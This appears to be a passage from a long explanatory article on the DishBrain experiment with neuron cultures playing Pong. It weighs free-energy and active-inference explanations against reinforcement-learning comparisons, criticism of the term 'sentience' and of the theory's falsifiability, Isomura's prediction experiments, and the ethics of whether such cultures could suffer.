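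The simulation shows at most that better play is possible without a reward, not that the cultures had none. A reinforcement-learning model that treated the regular pulses after a hit as rewards and the random pulses after a miss as punishments would also predict better play. *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces*, a 2025 review, describes feedback rules of this kind as "analogous to reinforcement learning paradigms" and gives Pong as an example.

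Expected free energy also contains something close to a reward. Friston and colleagues define the value of an outcome as the logarithm of its preferred probability, and a system comparing actions uses this value much as it would use a numerical reward. If a culture avoids noise because of its preferences, predicting its behaviour requires knowing those preferences, which are no easier to observe than what it finds rewarding.

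Active inference differs from basic reward-seeking because expected free energy counts reduced uncertainty in an action's favor, even when the action brings no preferred outcome. A culture that gave up some hits to receive more informative stimulation would therefore be better evidence for active inference than one that only improved at Pong, but the DishBrain team did not offer its cultures that choice.

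### Seventy rallies against three algorithms

Razi also joined a direct comparison between cultures and reinforcement learning after it had begun. An early version, *Biological Neurons vs Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Habibollahi, Khajehnejad and colleagues, 2022), does not list him as an author. He and his Monash colleague Aswin Paul contributed additional analysis to the fuller account, *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024). The published version is *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*.

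A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session. Khajehnejad and colleagues therefore gave each algorithm 70 rallies of training and scaled its run to 20 minutes. They used three well-known algorithms: Deep Q-Network (DQN), Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Each ran 150 times from different random starting points. The results below are for algorithms that received an image of the game. A long rally means at least three hits in a row.

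| Player | Hits per rally, minutes 0–5 | Hits per rally, minutes 6–20 | First ball missed, minutes 6–20 | Long rallies, minutes 6–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cells (174 sessions) | 0.651 | 0.854 | 49.3% | 10.4% |
| Mouse cells (110 sessions) | 0.716 | 0.852 | 50.2% | 12.0% |
| DQN | 0.709 | 0.738 | 50.1% | 10.2% |
| A2C | 0.705 | 0.738 | 50.3% | 10.0% |
| PPO | 0.716 | 0.709 | 53.3% | 8.5% |

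Both kinds of culture improved significantly in hits per rally and finished ahead of all three algorithms. Their advantage on the other measures was much smaller. Human cultures did significantly better than PPO in first-ball misses and long rallies, but not better than DQN or A2C.

The comparison had no empty dishes, so it doesn't show how well a chip without cells would have scored. Empty dishes in the 2022 study scored slightly higher than the cultures did here, but human cultures also scored much higher in that study, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

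The team compared the cultures with the algorithms over only 70 rallies, when the algorithms had barely begun to learn. When the team trained the algorithms on images for tens of thousands of episodes, all three eventually overtook the cultures. The 70-rally result therefore supports a claim about early learning speed in this game, not about how well either kind of system can eventually play.

Even the claim about speed applies only to the three algorithms that the team tested. All are model-free, meaning that they learn which actions lead to reward without learning to predict how the game works. The team left model-based methods, which often need less experience, for future work. The comparison also matched the number of rallies but not the starting points. The algorithms began with random settings, while the cultures had already spent weeks forming connections, although not by playing Pong.

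Khajehnejad and colleagues recognised that a 40 by 40 image might slow the algorithms down by giving them too much to process, so they tried two simpler kinds of input. The algorithms did no better, and the team concludes that the size of the image was not the problem. But by their own description, both simpler inputs left out important information. One gave the ball's position but not the paddle's, whereas the cultures' stimulation showed where the ball was relative to the paddle. The other gave only the change in the ball's and paddle's coordinates between two frames, which shows how they are moving but not where they are. An algorithm with no memory would struggle to choose a direction from either. These tests therefore can't rule out that the algorithms would have learned faster from a short, complete description of the game.

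### Planning and habit in the work with Aswin Paul

The comparison also included an active inference player. Paul, Isomura and Razi (2024) study the method it is based on in more detail in *On Predictive Planning and Counterfactual Learning in Active Inference*, which compares two ways of making decisions. In one, the agent uses its model to plan, calculating expected free energy backwards from the end of the task so that the amount of computation doesn't multiply with every extra step. They describe the goal-based planning in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* as a generalisation of this backward planning.

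The second, counterfactual learning, involves no planning. The agent builds up a table of how strongly each situation should lead to each action. It updates the table by giving each recent pairing of situation and action a weight of 1 − 2Γ, where Γ is a "risk" value that falls as the agent approaches a positive reward from the environment. A Γ of 0.9 gives a weight of −0.8, which makes the pairing less likely to recur, while a Γ of 0.2 gives a weight of +0.6, which makes it more likely.

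Counterfactual learning did better than planning at balancing a pole on a moving cart, which calls for quick responses, and it recovered well when the team halved the permitted range of movement after 100 episodes. Planning did better in a maze of 900 squares, where the shortest route takes 47 steps and random movement takes about 9,000. The planner learned to find its way within about ten episodes, while the counterfactual learner needed far more experience. Paul and colleagues see this as a trade-off between computation and data, and they propose a hybrid that shifts between the two methods depending on the situation.

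Khajehnejad and colleagues used counterfactual learning for the comparison with DishBrain, with 2,368 possible combinations of ball and paddle position. An agent that remembered its last seven pairings of situation and action performed about as well as the human cultures, and sometimes better. An agent that remembered only three did not improve significantly. Khajehnejad and colleagues call these findings preliminary and say that such an agent can mimic DishBrain, depending on parameters such as memory. The match is weak evidence about how cultures learn, because they report only two memory lengths, one of which failed, and nothing measured in the cells indicates that seven is the right number.

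The successful agent also fits poorly with claims made elsewhere about the cultures. Its risk value depends on a positive reward, whereas Friston and colleagues present the cultures' learning as needing no reward. Paul and colleagues say that the agent's update rules follow from minimising variational free energy, but it chooses actions from a learned table without predicting their results. Under the 2023 definitions, this makes the agent reactive rather than sentient, even though it matched the living cultures' scores.

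## Is the account unfalsifiable or too broad?

The strongest public protest against the DishBrain paper concerned its vocabulary. In March 2023 *Neuron*, the journal that had published the study, printed a letter titled *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Ilya Monosov of Washington University and Emmanuel Procyk of the University of Lyon wrote it, and 28 other researchers, most of them neuroscientists, commented on the draft and signed. The signatories defended the "widespread negative reaction" among scientists as legitimate. They objected above all to the claim that a single layer of cortical neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior" in a simulated game-world.

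All ten DishBrain authors replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They deny that they set out to oversell their work or create a media buzz, and say they meant their terms to be "deflationary", with "sentience" as narrowly technical as "surprise" or "belief". The 2022 paper defines sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition they added after readers commented on a 2021 preprint. For "intelligence", they cite a collection of at least 71 definitions and say their usage agrees with many of them.

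They also concede that their introduction left out earlier studies that the letter mentions, and blame a lack of space. To prevent similar disputes, they propose that papers include glossaries and that the field eventually agree on standard terms. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, which came out later in 2023, contains a glossary.

A glossary helps people who read the paper, but most people who encountered the claim saw only the title, which uses "exhibit sentience" without defining it. In everyday use and in most ethical writing, a sentient being is one that can feel. A Prindle Institute commentary on the ethics of lab-grown brains notes that the word carries "enormous moral weight". "Surprise" is a safer word to borrow from everyday language, because hardly anyone will change their view of how to treat a cell culture after learning that its surprise decreased.

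The technical meaning has also shifted. A heating system that learns a household's routine seems to satisfy the 2022 definition, since it responds to its sensors and adapts internally. The 2023 definition requires a system to choose actions by predicting their sensory consequences. This excludes a simple thermostat but seems to include a heating controller that forecasts the temperature under each setting and picks the best. Few people would call either the learning system or the forecasting controller sentient. The 71 definitions of intelligence don't help here because they define a different word, and the existence of so many is a reason to avoid using an undefined term in a title.

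The objection to "sentience" in the paper's title is sound, but replacing the word with "adaptive behaviour" would not change any of the experimental findings. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones welcomed the work while describing what the cultures did as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". The NESS (2022), a sceptics' blog, objects even to "playing Pong", arguing that software could have displayed the same stimulation and firing in hundreds of other ways. That objection goes too far, because the rules of the game determined which pulses the cells received next.

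### Would any result have counted against the account?

In 2022 Kagan and colleagues wrote that the free-energy principle "suggests a testable implication". In their reply to the letter, they wrote of making concepts "testable and falsifiable". Later in 2023, Friston and colleagues, including Razi and Kagan, wrote that the Pong results were "in one sense" "entirely predictable".

These statements can all be true, since a good test may come out as its designers expected. But Friston and colleagues give a weak reason for saying "entirely predictable". They appeal to a general result that two sparsely coupled networks will come to show generalised synchrony, meaning that the state of one depends in a regular way on the state of the other. A culture could synchronise with the game in this sense and still miss most of the balls. The general result doesn't imply that rallies should get longer,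 let alone within twenty minutes.

A deeper worry is that a principle true of everything that persists rules out no observation. Suppose the experiment had failed, and the cultures had settled into missing nine balls in ten. A defender of the principle could have proposed that the cells' model treats all the pulses after a miss as the same event, so that their randomness adds no surprise. The main uncertainty left would be whether the next ball brings a hit or a miss. That uncertainty averages 0.325 nats for a player that misses nine in ten and 0.691 nats for one that hits 53% of the time, as the human-cell cultures roughly did, so the worse player would minimise surprise better. Theorists who can choose the model after seeing the behaviour can probably find one that fits.

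Friston answers by comparing the free-energy principle to the principle of least action. He treats the general principle as a method for building models, and experiments test the models. This is reasonable, but if a failed prediction counts only against the particular model, a successful one mainly supports that model too. The principle can still gain support indirectly if models built on it regularly predict better than models built without it, though one experiment can't establish that.

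In 2022, Kagan and colleagues made a risky prediction that the cultures would get better at controlling the paddle. If the cultures had not improved with the original feedback, or had improved just as much without any, that would have counted against both this application of the theory and more ordinary ideas about how feedback shapes synapses. Spires-Jones found the results "not a surprise" because networks of neurons in the brain learn and adapt in this way. So the test could not favour the free-energy account over its competitors.

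The Silent condition is a clearer case of explanation after the fact. The introduction to the 2022 paper contains no prediction about silence. The explanation based on the ball's random restart appears in the discussion, introduced with "One interpretation is". In 2023, Friston and colleagues listed the unpredictable restart alongside the random pulses as part of the rationale for the experiment. The restart had always been part of the game, so the designers may have had this explanation in mind from the start, but they did not include it in their hypothesis.

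The team could have explained other results just as easily. If Silent cultures had done no better than those without feedback, the team could have said that four seconds of silence are perfectly predictable and give a culture nothing to avoid. If Silent cultures had played best, it could have pointed out that normalised entropy was highest after silence. For the Silent result to count as evidence, the team would have had to publish a model in advance that ranked the three conditions.

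### Predictions made in advance

The best reply to the charge of unfalsifiability comes from an experiment in which neither Razi nor Kagan took part. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that some people consider the principle irrefutable because it can describe any biological data. They therefore tested whether a model based on it could predict in advance how a culture would change. In 2018, Isomura and Friston had tested only whether recorded responses were consistent with the theory.

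The task was to separate two mixed signals, like picking out two voices at a party. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, independently of each other, and the experimenters turned them into pulses at 32 electrodes beneath a culture of rat cortical cells. Each of the first 16 electrodes followed source 1 with a probability of 75% and source 2 with a probability of 25%. For the other 16, the proportions were reversed. In each of 100 sessions, the culture received the same sequence of 256 patterns, one per second, and then rested for 244 seconds. Over time, some groups of neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2, although the culture received no signal identifying the sources.

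To predict this learning, Isomura and colleagues went through several steps:

1. They fitted a simple network model, with a single layer and two groups of neurons, to the responses in the first ten sessions.
2. From the equation for the network's activity they worked out a cost function, a quantity that the network's activity reduces.
3. They showed that this cost function has the same form as variational free energy under a particular generative model. Firing thresholds correspond to prior beliefs about whether a source is on, and connection strengths correspond to beliefs about how the sources produce the pulses.
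4. From the same function they derived a rule for how the connections should change, and ran it forward to session 100 without using any further recordings.

Across 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the model predicted more than 80% of the neurons' responses in the final session. The 4% is a squared error divided by the squared size of the connections, so the predicted strengths could typically be off by up to 20%. This is still a good forecast of ninety sessions from ten, and the experiments could have shown it to be wrong.

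The team also tested the account with two drugs, bicuculline, which makes a culture more excitable, and diazepam, which makes it less so. If firing thresholds encode prior beliefs, bicuculline should act like a belief that the sources are usually on, and diazepam like a belief that they are usually off. In simulations, raising the prior probability from the correct 0.5 to 0.8 or lowering it to 0.2 disrupted learning. Both drugs also disrupted learning in the living cultures, though the team ran only six experiments with bicuculline and seven with diazepam.

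*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, calls this work the most direct evidence yet for Bayesian inference in cultures. There is reason for caution about what it validates, because the team did not measure the connection strengths directly. They estimated them by fitting the same network model to the later recordings, so the prediction and its target share many assumptions.

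A physiologist could make the same forecast without mentioning free energy, by using Isomura and colleagues' learning rule. The rule combines Hebbian plasticity, in which neurons that fire together strengthen their connections, with a process that keeps activity within bounds. According to Isomura and colleagues, any network of this type whose activity and plasticity reduce a common cost function can also be described as performing Bayesian inference. The free-energy theory does add an interpretation of the thresholds, which suggested what the drugs should do. But the forecast mainly supports the network model, and supports the free-energy principle only as one way of arriving at that model.

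The experiment's main limitation as evidence about DishBrain is that its cultures, like those of 2018, could not act, so it did not test active inference. Friston and colleagues cite it as empirical validation of applying the free-energy principle to cultures, which is fair for cultures that only receive signals. A comparable forecast for Pong would specify a culture's model from its first few minutes of play and then predict its later rallies.

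### Thermostats, cells and dark rooms

Even if models based on the principle succeed, they may explain little about intelligence in particular. If single cells and immune systems also minimise free energy, then minimising it cannot be what distinguishes intelligent things.

Friston and colleagues answer this with their three classes of behaviour, which separate merely reactive systems such as thermostats from systems that plan. The distinction is useful, but it comes from adding planning to the model, and the free-energy principle does not specify which systems plan. Under the principle, internal states will look "as if" they track the outside world, which could be true whether or not the system plans. An account of intelligence would have to show that planning actually happens inside the system.

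In *The Problems with Prediction*, the philosopher Andrew Sims connects this dispute about scope with an older objection, the dark-room problem. If creatures act to minimise surprise, they should look for a dark, empty room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen. Animals don't do this, and any that did would starve.

The usual reply, which answers the simple version of the objection, is that surprise depends on the model. An animal adapted to a world of light, food and company expects to find them. If its model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a bright scene and 0.05 to total darkness, the bright scene carries a surprise of 0.693 nats and the darkness 2.996 nats. The dark room is therefore more surprising than the bright scene, and growing hunger would make it more so.

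Sims also points out that once "what the animal expects" covers everything it needs, the theory has trouble separating what is probable from what is valuable, since people sometimes want things they consider very unlikely. The theory also has to explain play and exploration. Free-energy theorists can give value to information, so that an agent has a reason to turn on the light, or appeal to expectations that evolution has built in. But if they can add a built-in expectation for every behaviour animals turn out to have, the explanation becomes trivial, and the dark-room problem becomes a problem of falsifiability again.

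In DishBrain the usual reply gives no clear prediction, because nobody knows what a culture expects. The Silent condition, in which four seconds without stimulation followed every miss, resembled a dark room. If the cultures' model came from the game, in which pulses kept arriving, silence should be surprising. But the cells had spent most of their lives on the chip without any stimulation. If their model came from that longer period, silence should be the least surprising input, and they should have learned to miss. An animal's evolutionary history gives theorists some independent evidence about its expectations, but cortical cells in a dish live in very different conditions from those in which their species evolved.

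Kathryn Nave makes a more fundamental criticism in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). Nave reads the free-energy principle as turning the drive for self-preservation into the single demand that a living system keep showing the same most likely pattern of activity, and argues that the purposive behaviour of living things goes beyond this. In its summary of the book, New Books Network places the principle in a tradition of analysing guided missiles and animals alike as systems that use feedback to stay stable.

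Nave's alternative is constraint closure, in which an organism's structures, such as membranes and enzymes, channel the flow of energy and materials that continually rebuilds them. In the Brain Inspired interview *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (2026), Nave describes the brain, too, as "constantly falling apart, constantly rebuilding itself". Unlike the free-energy principle, constraint closure distinguishes a cell from a thermostat, because a cell soon breaks down if it stops maintaining itself, while a thermostat's parts last just as well whether or not it controls the temperature.

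Applied to DishBrain, Nave's approach would separate how the cells stay alive from how well they play Pong. The cells maintain themselves, but missing the ball does not threaten them, since technicians supply nutrients either way. Pong would therefore not matter to a culture in the way that finding food matters to an animal. But constraint closure is itself very broad. A bacterium has it, so it can at most identify the kind of system in which intelligence might arise. Nave makes a stronger case that the free-energy principle leaves out something about life than that constraint closure can explain intelligence.

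### If the theory is right, could a culture suffer?

Unlike the other critics, Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, accept the theoretical framework behind DishBrain for the sake of argument and ask what it would mean for the cells. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms, partly in work with Friston, has proposed that conscious creatures feel rising uncertainty as unpleasant and falling uncertainty as pleasant. DishBrain trains cultures by exposing them to uncertainty whenever they fail. A culture that plays 69 rallies in twenty minutes, about the average in the later comparison with algorithms, receives random pulses for 276 seconds, or 23% of the session.

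Milford and colleagues then apply four conditions for suffering from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. The system must be capable of conscious experience, have a model of itself so that the experience is its own, have preferences that events can frustrate, and be unable to distance itself from the resulting bad state. They argue that prediction errors would supply the bad state on Solms's theory, and that nothing suggests a culture could distance itself from that state. They consider a rudimentary self-model possible but unproven. Consciousness itself is doubtful at this size, because a culture has about a million cells and a human brain has almost a hundred billion neurons.

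They conclude that DishBrain gives no clear evidence of suffering but is compatible with Metzinger's conditions, and that later versions might meet them. Until researchers agree on how to recognise consciousness, they want strict limits on the number and type of neurons in such experiments, on their uses and on how long they last. They do not call for a ban on all related research.

The argument depends on inferring an unpleasant feeling from surprise, a mathematical quantity. The free-energy principle does not require that inference, and Solms's theory must also require some degree of complexity, or it would attribute feelings to every system that minimises surprise. Milford and colleagues attribute the assumptions to DishBrain's creators as a group, but Friston is the only one of the ten whose name is on the theory of feeling. In a separate ethics commentary, Kagan and other co-authors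 distinguish sentience from consciousness and oppose applying the precautionary principle to this research.

Opinion outside the DishBrain team is also divided. In *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence*, Nestor and Wilson (2025) warn that precautions based on speculation could burden useful research on organoids (three-dimensional lab-grown tissue). They call it a category mistake to treat organised electrical activity as a sign of sentience. One of their reasons, that organoids lack structured input and output, applies less well to DishBrain because the game supplies a crude form of both. The review *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* argues that dismissing the concern is premature.

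Existing measurements are unlikely to resolve the disagreement. Researchers can assess consciousness in unresponsive patients by applying a magnetic pulse to the cortex and measuring how complex the brain's response is. Milford and colleagues expect that a culture has too few neurons to score highly on this test. They add that nobody would know how to interpret a score from a dish, since even healthy infants score differently from adults.
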